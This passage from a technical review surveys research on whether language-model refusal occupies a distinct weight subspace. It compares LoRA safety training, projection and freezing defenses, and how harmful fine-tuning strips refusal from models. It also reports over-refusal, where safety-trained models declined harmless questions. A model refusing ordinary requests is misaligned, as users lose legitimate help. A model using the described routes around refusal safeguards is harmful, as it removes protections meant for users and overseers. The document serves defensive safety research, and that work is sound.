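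The two harmful sets also differ in form as well as topic, since one contains requests and the other contains statements about social groups. The researchers reran the analysis with tokens from earlier in the answer, and with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset in place of mathematics, and got similar results. Both reruns used the same overlap measure, so they don't address the problem of position.

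Ponkshe and colleagues see no conflict with experiments that steer refusal. In their view, steering shows that a direction controls refusal in one version of a model at one layer. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety alone and that developers can edit it without affecting anything else. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*. The later title added the word "linearly", which fits the evidence better because the experiments test only linear subspaces. In the weights, they test only the subspaces that SVD finds in the difference between two models. The experiments therefore can't rule out a set of weights or a nonlinear feature that is specific to safety but that such differences don't reveal.

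The paper's practical conclusion is that it will be hard for projection-based defenses to reduce harm without a comparable loss of utility. Some later defenses reportedly improve both safety and utility, including the one that Zhang et al. (2026) tested on Llama 2 in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*.

### Refusal training that leaves other abilities intact

Training a model on refusals alone damages its other abilities when all the weights are fine-tuned. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA avoids most of this damage, which suggests that safety is not always entangled with general learning.

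Researchers trained chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. They updated all the weights in one version and used LoRA with rank 8 in another. In a third, they updated all the weights but added 12,000 ordinary examples to the training data, the usual remedy when fine-tuning weakens a model's other abilities. The table gives attack success on two sets of jailbreaks and scores on three ordinary tests. MT-Bench scores for conversations range from 1 to 10.

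| Model and test | Original | All weights, safety data | All weights, mixed data | LoRA, safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak attacks | 40.05% | 0.05% | 16.25% | 7.80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SG-Bench attacks | 36.63% | 0.08% | 2.26% | 0.85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 7.65 | 6.64 | 6.80 | 7.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 70.43% | 67.22% | 68.84% | 69.47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 71.2% | 60.4% | 61.4% | 70.2% |
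| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak attacks | 18.30% | 0.05% | 15.30% | 0.45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SG-Bench attacks | 10.82% | 0.01% | 3.17% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 7.43 | 6.06 | 7.10 | 7.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 54.48% | 9.34% | 63.41% | 53.49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 45.8% | 32.6% | 42.0% | 45.6% |

In both models, LoRA blocked more attacks than full fine-tuning on mixed data and came within about a point of the original scores on MMLU and mathematics. Scores fell further in two other models, with MMLU dropping from 56.8% to 53.4% in a Mistral model and mathematics accuracy dropping from 74.8% to 71.0% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. LoRA blocked fewer attacks with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning, and 29.4% of the WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-7B still succeeded after DPO.

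The drop to 9.34% on MMLU can't be a loss of knowledge, because guessing among four options would give 25%. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that models like this one often refused harmless questions. Over-refusal is therefore part of what LoRA prevents. The researchers did not test the LoRA models on a benchmark such as XSTest, so those models may still refuse too many requests that only sound dangerous.

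### How close to orthogonal the LoRA update is

Mou and colleagues attribute these results to geometry. They used SVD to find the eight directions in the incoming activations that each original weight matrix responds to most, and the eight that its safety update responds to most. For each matrix, they took the largest cosine between any direction from one set and any from the other. Among the matrices where this value was highest, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model already uses.

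A cosine below 0.1 is close to what chance would produce. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Comparing eight directions with eight others gives 64 cosines per matrix, or about 14,000 across the 224 attention and MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. The largest of that many random values would be around 0.06. So the LoRA update is about as unrelated to the model's strongest directions as a random update would be. The high similarity under full fine-tuning is the result that needs explaining.

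Eight directions are also a small part of what the model uses. The researchers argue that the update and the original matrix don't interfere with each other if each responds only to inputs that the other ignores, but a trained weight matrix normally responds to inputs in every direction, only more strongly in some. The earlier example was a matrix that stretches inputs threefold east to west and shrinks them to a tenth north to south. A north–south update is perpendicular to that matrix's strongest direction, yet the matrix still responds to north–south inputs.

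Their comparison of activations is more direct evidence. They gave the models 400 harmless and jailbreak instructions and measured how far safety training had moved the activations at the last token. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA moved them less on harmless instructions and more on jailbreaks. LoRA's weight update was larger in most layers, so a smaller update cannot explain why it did less damage.

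Mou and colleagues compared a safety LoRA update for Llama-3.1-8B with updates trained on 4,000 examples each of finance and code. The safety update had the lowest similarity to the original weights and reduced general abilities the least. This supports the idea that refusal is easier to add separately than other skills. But refusals resemble each other much more than answers about finance or code do. Training the model to give one stock reply to every question about the weather would show whether the advantage is specific to safety or shared by any narrow, repetitive behavior.

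In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained with ordinary LoRA refuse less reliably than fully fine-tuned ones because safety directions are mixed with unrelated concepts, which makes the right subspace hard to find. But in their tests on three base models, ordinary LoRA came within two percentage points of full fine-tuning on the share of safe answers and scored higher on general ability.

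The proposed remedy starts the LoRA update in directions taken from sparse autoencoder features that differ between safe and unsafe answers. For Gemma-2-2B, this raised the share of safe answers from 87.6% to 96.8%. Adding a penalty meant to keep the activations inside the safety subspace during training lowered the share slightly, to 95.2%. Starting in the subspace therefore helped, but the model learned to refuse slightly better when its activations were free to leave it.

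### LoRA safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, are a harder test because safety training can noticeably weaken their reasoning. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made them safe but worse at mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with slight losses in some cases, such as programming in the 14-billion-parameter model, and gains in others.

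A rank-1 LoRA update to each MLP matrix was enough. In the 14-billion-parameter model, updating only the up-projection in each layer worked about as well as updating all three MLP matrices, and updating only 16 middle layers worked nearly as well as updating all 48.

Full fine-tuning on the same data produced updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank is a matrix's squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of its largest singular value, and it estimates how many directions contribute substantially to the matrix. The same refusal behavior can therefore come from an update with one direction per matrix or with dozens. An update's rank depends partly on the training method, so a high-rank alignment update does not show that refusal requires many directions.

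Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the advantage of LoRA with a simplified linear model. It first learns a base task, standing for reasoning, and then a second task, standing for refusal. Each task has its own signal in a separate subspace, and each also has a little noise in the directions outside its signal. Full fine-tuning on the second task continues until it has fitted the noise as well, which erases the base task. LoRA has a limited number of directions and spends them first on the strong signal. If r is the rank of LoRA, s is the rank that the second task needs, and D is the number of directions over which the base task is spread, then the damage to the base task is at most about

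C × (r − s) / D,

where C is the loss from forgetting the base task entirely and r is at least s. With three more directions than necessary and a base task spread over 100, the damage is at most about 3% of C. The result depends on the assumption that the two tasks have perpendicular signals. It explains how LoRA can preserve a separation between safety and reasoning that already exists in the data, but it can't show that real models have one.

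The theory also implies that LoRA should work poorly when the ability being preserved is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found no good trade-off in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and suggest that following instructions needs fewer dimensions than reasoning. But Mou and colleagues got good results from larger chat models, so model size or the choice of tests may matter more than whether the model is a reasoning model.

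Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tested the geometric explanation. In most parts of the model, LoRA updates overlapped less with the original weights than full updates did, but the difference was sometimes small. Penalizing overlap during training brought no consistent gain, though it should have helped if low overlap protects reasoning. Removing the part of the finished update that lay along the original weights' 64 strongest input and output directions made the model less safe, so the researchers had to scale up the remainder to compensate. The scaled version did better than ordinary LoRA on mathematics and science but had mixed results on programming. Low overlap may contribute to LoRA's success, but these results suggest it is not the main reason.

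### Why the measurements disagree

The studies by Ponkshe and Mou can both be right because they compare different things.

| Study | Compares | With |
|---|---|---|
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Updates from mathematics and harmful data | The alignment update, and each other |
| Mou and colleagues | A refusal update | The strongest directions of the original weights |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | A refusal update | The original weights of a reasoning model |
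| Wei and colleagues | Output directions during refusals | Output directions during ordinary answers |

Mou and colleagues did not compare their refusal update with an update from training on mathematics. The two updates could both be perpendicular to the original model's strongest directions and still overlap heavily with each other. The study's results therefore show that adding refusal need not damage existing abilities, but they don't show that later training on mathematics will preserve refusal.

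The two groups also compare different directions. Each piece in an SVD responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. Ponkshe and colleagues compare the output directions of updates, while Mou and colleagues compare the input directions. For example, suppose one update to a small matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and another has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Both write only to the first output, but one responds to the first input and the other to the second. Their output overlap is 1 and their input overlap is 0, so they would be identical in direction by Ponkshe and colleagues' formulas and perpendicular by the measure Mou and colleagues used. Safety and mathematics updates could plausibly have this relationship, if both change how the model answers but respond to different prompts.

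Neither side alone determines whether two behaviors interfere. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a more exact condition. Collect a layer's inputs on ordinary tasks as the columns of a matrix K. A safety update Δ leaves the layer's output on those tasks unchanged if

ΔK = 0, because then (W + Δ)K = WK.

This condition depends on the inputs the layer actually receives, not on the size of the original weights or the direction of another update. The pruning work of Wei and colleagues is closer to this approach because it ranks directions by the outputs they produce on real examples. This helps explain how it found directions that matter for refusal but matter little for ordinary answers, even though Ponkshe and colleagues found no such separation in weight differences.

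Safety behavior that seems scattered over individual weights can also be more concentrated in another basis. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of a Llama 2 model in coordinates based on its activations during refusals, which does not change what the model computes. They then fine-tuned the model on another task while freezing the 10% of numbers that mattered most for refusal. The average attack success score was 33.95 when they froze ordinary weights and 14.67 when they froze numbers in the new coordinates. But the main directions in a model's activations during refusals are also likely to be active during other text, so a basis that concentrates safety may concentrate other abilities too.

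### Building a separate update on purpose

Ordinary alignment may leave no distinct safety subspace because the training doesn't require one. Developers optimize safety together with other skills, and full fine-tuning can use any direction that lowers the loss. LoRA restricts how many directions training can use but not which ones, while other methods restrict both.

The null-space method projects each safety gradient so that the update approximately satisfies ΔK = 0 for a sample of general reasoning data. With enough varied text, K would span every input direction and no nonzero update could satisfy the condition exactly, so in practice such methods have to restrict updates to directions that ordinary inputs use only weakly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead uses gradients from a few small datasets to estimate which directions matter for abilities such as reasoning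 and coding, and keeps safety updates out of those directions. It updates this estimate periodically because the important directions can shift as the weights change.

Yu and colleagues imposed a separation by choosing which weights could change. The refusal circuit changed during ordinary safety training. When they searched for it again at each of 20 checkpoints, starting from the previous circuit, the overlap between neighboring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%. When they allowed safety training to change only the original circuit, the models kept 99.58% of their original abilities on average and refused 58% fewer harmless requests than models with ordinary safety training. Repeated searches of the same model found different circuits, so the separation does not depend on a unique place for refusal in the model and came at least partly from the restriction on training.

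A separate safety update is therefore possible, even if standard alignment does not produce one. Such an update protects the abilities the model had when safety training began, but a later developer's fine-tuning can still change the same weights or bypass them.

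## Whether protecting a safety region during fine-tuning preserves refusal

Developers who fine-tune a chat model usually want it to learn a new task without losing its refusals. If they know which region refusal depends on, they can freeze its weights. They can also let training change all the weights, but only in certain directions. Most of these defenses assume that fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing the region. If training can bypass the region, as in the three-weight example, protecting it does little to preserve refusal.

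### Keeping updates inside the alignment subspace

An early defense corrects a LoRA update after training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the alignment update V of each matrix and treat the output directions that V uses as safe. Projecting the LoRA update Δ onto these directions gives CΔ, where

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

They then compute the cosine similarity between Δ and CΔ. A low value means that Δ points mostly away from the alignment directions. They replace Δ with CΔ when the similarity is below a chosen threshold and leave the other matrices unchanged, because projecting more of them loses more of the new skill. The method needs no safety data or further training.

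The formula cannot isolate a smaller subspace when the matrices are square, as are the two that the researchers trained in each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The inverse then exists only if the columns of V span the whole space, in which case C leaves every update unchanged. Yet the researchers report that this version lowered the harmfulness score of a model trained on harmful examples from 4.66 without the defense to 1.18, on a five-point scale. Rounding errors in the inverse, or some other numerical effect, may have produced that result.

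Their main results use a faster approximation, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. Unlike a projection, it scales each direction of an update by a factor that depends on how strongly alignment changed that direction. Suppose alignment changed a two-by-two matrix by 0.3 in the top left corner, by 0.1 in the bottom right, and not at all elsewhere. The approximation multiplies the top row of any later update by 0.28 and the bottom row by 0.03, so it shrinks the update as well as redirecting it. If alignment had changed the weights twice as much, both factors would double.

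In the most realistic test, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Attack success was 45.5% with ordinary LoRA and 8.8% with Safe LoRA, which replaced the update in only 7 of 64 matrices. The summarization score was 34% before fine-tuning, 50.7% with ordinary LoRA, and 49.8% with Safe LoRA. Adding ten safety examples to the training data did almost as well as Safe LoRA, with 10.3% attack success and a summarization score of 50.2%. But on the much larger Alpaca dataset, attack success was 80% with the safety examples and 6.7% with Safe LoRA.

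*AsFT* (2025) applies a similar idea during training, with a penalty that keeps updates close to the alignment direction. Results differ widely between studies. When Zhang et al. trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples, AsFT reduced the share of harmful answers from 56.0% to 14.4% and raised accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%. In tests by Kim and colleagues, AsFT cut average attack success on the same model from 20.8% to 5.3%, but mathematics accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 41.2% for full fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues measured the model's mathematics accuracy at about 20% before fine-tuning, so in Kim's tests AsFT may have kept the model safe by preventing it from learning much.

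Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replace the threshold with gradual shrinking. They find the main output directions and the main input directions of the alignment update, and split each LoRA update into four blocks according to whether it lies inside or outside on each side. They keep the block that lies inside on both sides and multiply each other block by

1 / (1 + E/R),

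where E is the block's squared length and R is the squared length of the kept block plus 5% of the total. For example, suppose the kept block has a squared length of 1 and the others have 1, 2 and 6. Then R is 1.5, and the multipliers are 0.60, 0.43 and 0.20. If almost nothing lies inside on both sides, a multiplier can fall to about 0.05, so the gradual rule can still remove nearly all of an update.

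The researchers trained two small models on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correction reduced attack success from 60.6% with ordinary LoRA to 1.7%, but the model kept only 60% of its gain in instruction following. In Gemma-3-4B-it, attack success fell from 48.9% to 1.4%, and the model followed instructions slightly better than with ordinary LoRA. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases, so these figures don't show how harmful the remaining answers were.

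Several groups have also tested Safe LoRA on mixtures of useful and harmful data. The table gives task scores before fine-tuning, after ordinary LoRA, and after Safe LoRA.

| Source and model | Harmful answers, LoRA → Safe LoRA | Task score, original → LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 45.5% → 8.8% | 34.0% → 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Hsu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 20.6% → 10.3% | 28.7% → 49.4% → 49.0% |
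| Zhang et al., Llama-2-7B | 56.0% → 36.0% | 13.8% → 23.8% → 23.6% |
| Zhang et al., Qwen-2-7B | 30.0% → 10.4% | 49.0% → 66.4% → 50.4% |
| Zhang et al., Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% → 6.0% | 77.2% → 69.8% → 77.0% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.6% → 62.1% | 73.6% → 83.0% → 80.9% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | 48.9% → 4.0% | 76.5% → 84.4% → 85.1% |

In the tests by Zhang et al., Safe LoRA removed most of the harmfulness only where it also undid the fine-tuning. The Qwen and Gemma models returned almost exactly to their original mathematics scores, while the Llama model kept its new skill and much of its harmfulness. The summarization tests and the Gemma-3 test are better evidence for the method because those models kept what they had learned.

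### Projecting an update compared with shrinking it

If a defense makes a fine-tuning update much smaller, the model moves back toward its original weights and should recover some refusals, whichever directions remain in the update. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested how much of the benefit of projection comes from making the update smaller. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples until it refused none of the test requests, then applied a version of Safe LoRA to every trained matrix. As a control, they shrank each original update to the length of its projected version without changing its direction.

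Projection left only 8% to 17% of the update's length and restored refusal to 88–96% in one training setup and 80–94% in another. Shrinking the update by the same amount without projection restored refusal to 48–78% and 28–70%, respectively. Much of the recovery therefore came from making the update smaller, but using the alignment directions provided an additional benefit against ordinary harmful fine-tuning. When the harmful fine-tuning had been designed to withstand a different repair, shrinking alone restored refusal just as well as projection.

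The training data in this test were all harmful, so the test can't show whether projection would have preserved a useful skill. Refusal also depended heavily on the threshold. The figures above come from projecting every matrix, but at a threshold of 0.5, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues give as the default in the released Safe LoRA code, refusal stayed at or below 4%. This may help explain why Safe LoRA failed on their own Llama model.

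Lee and colleagues also tried a repair that doesn't use the alignment update, removing the two strongest directions from each matrix of the harmful update. After short fine-tuning of the attention matrices, this restored refusal to at least 76% in four models, while removing two random directions never restored it above 26%. Most of the harm in those short runs was therefore concentrated in a few directions of the update. When the MLP matrices were also trained, the repair restored refusal to 85% on average after one pass over the data but only to 34% after eight. The harmful part of an update can thus have few dimensions early in training even if refusal has no permanent location in the weights.

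### Keeping updates away from what harmful prompts use

Other defenses start from the model's activations on harmful prompts. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) computes a fixed module from safety data and adds it to the LoRA update. As Zhang et al. describe it, the module keeps new features from fine-tuning perpendicular to the model's original safety features. In the tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, SaLoRA reduced attack success in the Llama model from 60.6% to 40.6%, but in the Gemma model attack success with SaLoRA was 54.6%, higher than with ordinary LoRA.

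GuardSpace, a method by Zhang et al., limits the inputs for which fine-tuning can change a layer's output. The researchers run several hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X.

- They rank the components of the weight matrix W by how much they contribute to the layer's output on harmful prompts, using the SVD of WXXᵀ. Training starts from the 128 weakest components, and the rest stay frozen.
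- They build a projection P onto the input directions that X does not use, so that PX = 0. If the trainable matrices are B and A, the layer uses the product BAP, which has no effect on the collected inputs because BAPX = 0.

The null-space method for safety training uses the same condition, ΔK = 0, but for ordinary prompts instead of harmful ones. If the first layer's outputs on a harmful prompt don't change, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on through the network.

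The guarantee is only approximate. A typical layer in a 7-billion-parameter model has 4,096 input directions. A few hundred prompts can contain more tokens than that, and then no direction is completely unused. The method must also generalize from the sampled prompts to new ones. With 120 prompts, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 24.8% of the time, but with more than about 220 prompts the rate settled at 4% to 6%.

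When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on the mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers was 56.0% with ordinary LoRA and 3.6% with GuardSpace, and its accuracy was 23.8% and 28.0%, respectively. GuardSpace also reduced the rate from 30.0% to 3.2% in Qwen-2-7B and from 50.0% to 2.8% in Gemma-2-9B, with accuracy within about a point of ordinary LoRA. When 20% of the Llama model's training data was harmful, the rate was 2.4% with GuardSpace, 20.8% with AsFT and 40.8% with Safe LoRA. Differences of a few points mean little here, because the rate for ordinary LoRA fell from 56% to 34% when the harmful share rose from 10% to 15%, then rose to 60% at 20%.

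Of GuardSpace's two parts, the projection provided nearly all the protection. Without it, harmful answers rose to 52.0%, almost as high as with ordinary LoRA, so freezing the components that mattered most on harmful prompts did almost nothing by itself. With the projection and an ordinary starting point, harmful answers rose only to 5.2%. The projection works by limiting the update's effect on harmful prompts, wherever refusal resides in the weights.

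### What each defense assumes

The defenses appear to give opposite advice, since some keep updates close to alignment and others keep them away from safety features.

| Method | What it lets fine-tuning change | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | In dissimilar matrices, mainly the output directions that alignment changed | Moving along alignment directions is safe |
| AsFT | Mainly the alignment direction, with a penalty on the rest | The same |
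| CSULoRA | The part that matches alignment on both sides, and a reduced share of the rest | The same for both input and output directions |
| SaLoRA | Features perpendicular to the original safety features | Safety data reveal the features that refusal needs |
| GuardSpace | Responses to input directions that harmful prompts use little | The sampled prompts represent other harmful prompts |

Safe LoRA restricts the directions an update writes to, while GuardSpace restricts the inputs it responds to. One update could therefore satisfy both, even though the two pieces of advice seem contradictory.

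The assumption behind Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA is harder to defend. The alignment update also taught the model chat format, style and other skills, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful training raised harmfulness more through the update's directions than through random ones. A subspace also includes the opposite of each of its directions, so the part that Safe LoRA keeps can weaken refusal as well as strengthen it. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace is only a proxy for safety and may mix it with unrelated learning. GuardSpace avoids this problem because it doesn't require a distinct safety subspace. Its success shows that refusal can be protected in some conditions, but isn't evidence that refusal has directions of its own. Comparing GuardSpace with a projection built from harmless text would test whether the protection depends on the prompts being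 harmful.

### Reading safety scores against capability

A defense can keep a model safe by preventing it from learning the new task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should choose fine-tuning settings by accuracy on that task, as a practitioner would, and then compare safety. Studies of SaLoRA and Safe LoRA used different layers, learning rates, numbers of training passes, harmful questions and judges, so their safety scores are hard to compare.

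Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness usually rose during the first two passes through the fine-tuning data and fell later, while accuracy generally kept rising. Testing after only one pass could therefore exaggerate both the damage from ordinary fine-tuning and the benefit of a defense.

The table compares the most accurate LoRA model with two versions of Safe LoRA, one chosen for accuracy and the other for safety. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then the share of harmful answers. All the training data were harmless.

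| Model and task | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science with reasoning | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, science with reasoning | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice science | 86.9%, 48.7% | 85.9%, 5.8% | 84.8%, 4.5% |

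For Llama on mathematics, choosing the safest version would lower accuracy by 18 points and prevent less than one additional harmful answer per 100 requests. For the two 8-billion-parameter models on science with reasoning, Safe LoRA lowered accuracy, and its most accurate version also gave harmful answers more often. For the smaller Qwen model on mathematics, Safe LoRA raised accuracy and reduced harmful answers.

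The last row shows the largest improvement in safety, but Safe LoRA also made the model more coherent. Without it, the model had given incoherent single-letter replies, which the judge often mistook for unsafe answers. The fall from 48.7% to 4.5% may therefore show that the model recovered its ability to write sentences more than its tendency to refuse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, alongside safety scores, because high perplexity can reveal garbled answers.

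How much utility the repair appears to preserve also depends on how utility is measured. When Lee and colleagues removed the strongest directions from updates trained on mixed data, the models kept 98% of their improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in how much wording their own answers shared with the reference answers.

### Freezing the weights that matter for refusal

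Freezing a safety region tests more directly whether it protects refusal. Wei and colleagues ranked the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat by importance for refusal, froze the top-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the rest on everyday instructions from Alpaca. With nothing frozen, the attack success rate was 53% after 10 examples, 91% after 50 and 94% after 100. Freezing 48% of the weights lowered the rate to 34% after 10 examples but did not change it after 50 or 100. With 67% frozen, the rate was 23%, 85% and 89% after 10, 50 and 100 examples.

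Two-thirds of the weights is far more than the 3% that Wei and colleagues removed to disable refusal. A small region can therefore be necessary for refusal in the original model, and training can still undo refusal by changing weights outside it. These examples were also ordinary instructions, not ones chosen to get around the frozen weights.

Kim and colleagues found more benefit from freezing when they varied the share of frozen weights in their Llama 2 model. Average attack success was 53.8% with no frozen weights, 34.0% with 10% frozen, 21.4% with 30% and 18.4% with 50%. Freezing half of a model restricts all training, so a comparison with freezing randomly chosen weights would help show how much the choice of weights mattered. In another test, a published method that freezes safety neurons left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an attack success of 54.4% after mathematics training, compared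 with 9.3% for ordinary full fine-tuning. The methods used different learning rates, which may explain part of that gap.

### Freezing the layers where refusal recovers

The safety-layers method, published in 2025, looks for the consecutive middle layers that let an aligned model distinguish malicious requests from ordinary ones, then freezes them during fine-tuning. The published ranges include layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-chat, but Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the step that sets the exact boundaries. According to Lee and colleagues, the original tests fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions and on backdoor data, which trains a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. Freezing the layers largely preserved refusal in those tests, while full fine-tuning destroyed it.

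Lee and colleagues tested whether protecting a safety region also preserves refusal when models are trained on harmful questions and answers. They used six models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tulu-3-8B, two sizes of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was coherent and contained a refusal phrase. The models refused between 91% and 100% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and at most 6% after LoRA training on 100 harmful examples.

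The fine-tuned models' activations still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. A simple classifier trained on the original model's activations scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time. But most of this distinction seems to come from pretraining. In three base models without safety training, similar classifiers reached 91% to 94%, compared with 95% to 98% in the aligned versions. Even a classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached about 84%.

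To locate the damage, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the original model's, for the prompt and every token of the answer. If the model then refuses, the changes in later layers aren't enough to prevent refusal when those layers receive undamaged input. As the researchers moved the replacement to later layers, refusal returned abruptly. They define the recovery depth as the first tested layer at which refusal reaches at least half of its maximum.

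They then froze every layer up to the recovery depth (18 of 32 layers in Llama) and repeated the harmful training. After 100 harmful examples, refusal rates still fell to between 0% and 4% in all six models. Full fine-tuning of Llama gave the same result. Freezing the published safety layers in four other models left refusal at 19% or less, no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. This shows that the original results on ordinary data don't extend to training on harmful answers, though it doesn't contradict them.

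In the restricted Llama model, the recovery depth moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, which was further than freezing the layers required. The depth had to move to at least layer 18, the first layer that training could change, because the fine-tuned and original models are identical before that layer and replacing one model's activations with the other's there changes nothing. In a separate run that froze only layers 0 to 5, the depth stayed at layer 15. Llama therefore seems to have lost its refusals in a different way once the usual layers were frozen.

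The relocation was smaller in the other models. The new recovery depth was two layers above the frozen part in Tulu and the smaller OLMo model, two or three in the larger OLMo model, four in Yi, and four to nine in Qwen. These models all lost refusal through later layers, but they give weaker evidence of relocation over many layers.

Freezing preserved some harmlessness but not refusal. In the larger OLMo model, a judge rated 89% to 95% of answers as unsafe without freezing, and 23% to 63% with it. Across the six models, freezing raised the share of answers that were neither refusals nor unsafe from 7% to 30%, and two-thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, one model that was asked for a program to steal a company's data answered only that doing so was illegal and unethical. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had little of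 this effect, so the choice of layers mattered.

### When freezing works

Freezing layers preserves refusal much better when the fine-tuning data contains few harmful examples than when it contains many. The table gives refusal rates across repeated runs. The control was a model with the same number of layers frozen at the other end of the network.

| Model | Harmful examples | No freezing | Frozen up to recovery depth | Control |
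|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama, protection held with 10 harmful examples but had collapsed by 25. For Llama and the smaller OLMo model, the control shows that the position of the frozen layers mattered. In Yi, freezing the layers at either end worked about equally well, so the result provides little evidence about a particular region.

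Lee and colleagues also trained Llama on 100 examples, five of them harmful, to imitate accidental contamination. The model refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests with freezing and at most 10% without it. With freezing, it still learned the new task, though slightly less well. When 15 of the 100 examples were harmful, refusal with freezing fell to between 8% and 14%.

Five harmful examples out of 100 is a contamination rate of 5%, but the number of harmful examples may matter more than the rate. A dataset of 20,000 examples with the same rate, like the one Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used, contains 1,000 harmful examples. Freezing failed when the data contained 100 harmful examples and nothing else, so a developer with a large dataset can't assume 5% contamination is safe.

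### Accidental erosion and deliberate removal

A company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages may unintentionally weaken its refusals. The company can at least partly protect refusal in this case. GuardSpace and CSULoRA kept the rate of harmful answers near its original level in mixed-data tests, and freezing worked when only a few examples were harmful. The company can also inspect the fine-tuned model, measure what it has learned, and train it again on refusals. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to restore refusal after ordinary fine-tuning, so a more complicated defense should have to outperform that remedy at the same task accuracy.

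Freezing and projection are applied during training, so someone who wants to remove refusal from an open-weight model can simply fine-tune it without them. These methods can constrain an adversary only when a provider keeps the weights and runs the fine-tuning itself.

Even then, the customer chooses the data. The freezing defense failed in all six models with 100 harmful examples, which anyone could collect. GuardSpace did much better when a fifth of the data was harmful, but a fixed share of harmful examples is an easier test than an adversary who adapts to the projection. Current evidence supports using these defenses to reduce accidental damage when a trusted party controls the training, but not relying on them to stop deliberate removal of refusal.

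## Whether safety can be added or kept when models are merged

Freezing weights helps only developers who control the fine-tuning. Someone who downloads a finished model, or combines several, has only the weights to work with, but weight arithmetic may still help. Huang and colleagues' chat vector transferred refusal to a Chinese model, along with everything else learned in chat training. A safety vector would transfer only refusal, so developers could add it to any fine-tuned copy of the same model, much as they might attach a small LoRA safety update.

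### Adding a safety vector back

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced the best-known version, RESTA ("restoring safety through task arithmetic"). They write a fine-tuned model's weights as

θ(fine-tuned) = θ(aligned) + t − λs,

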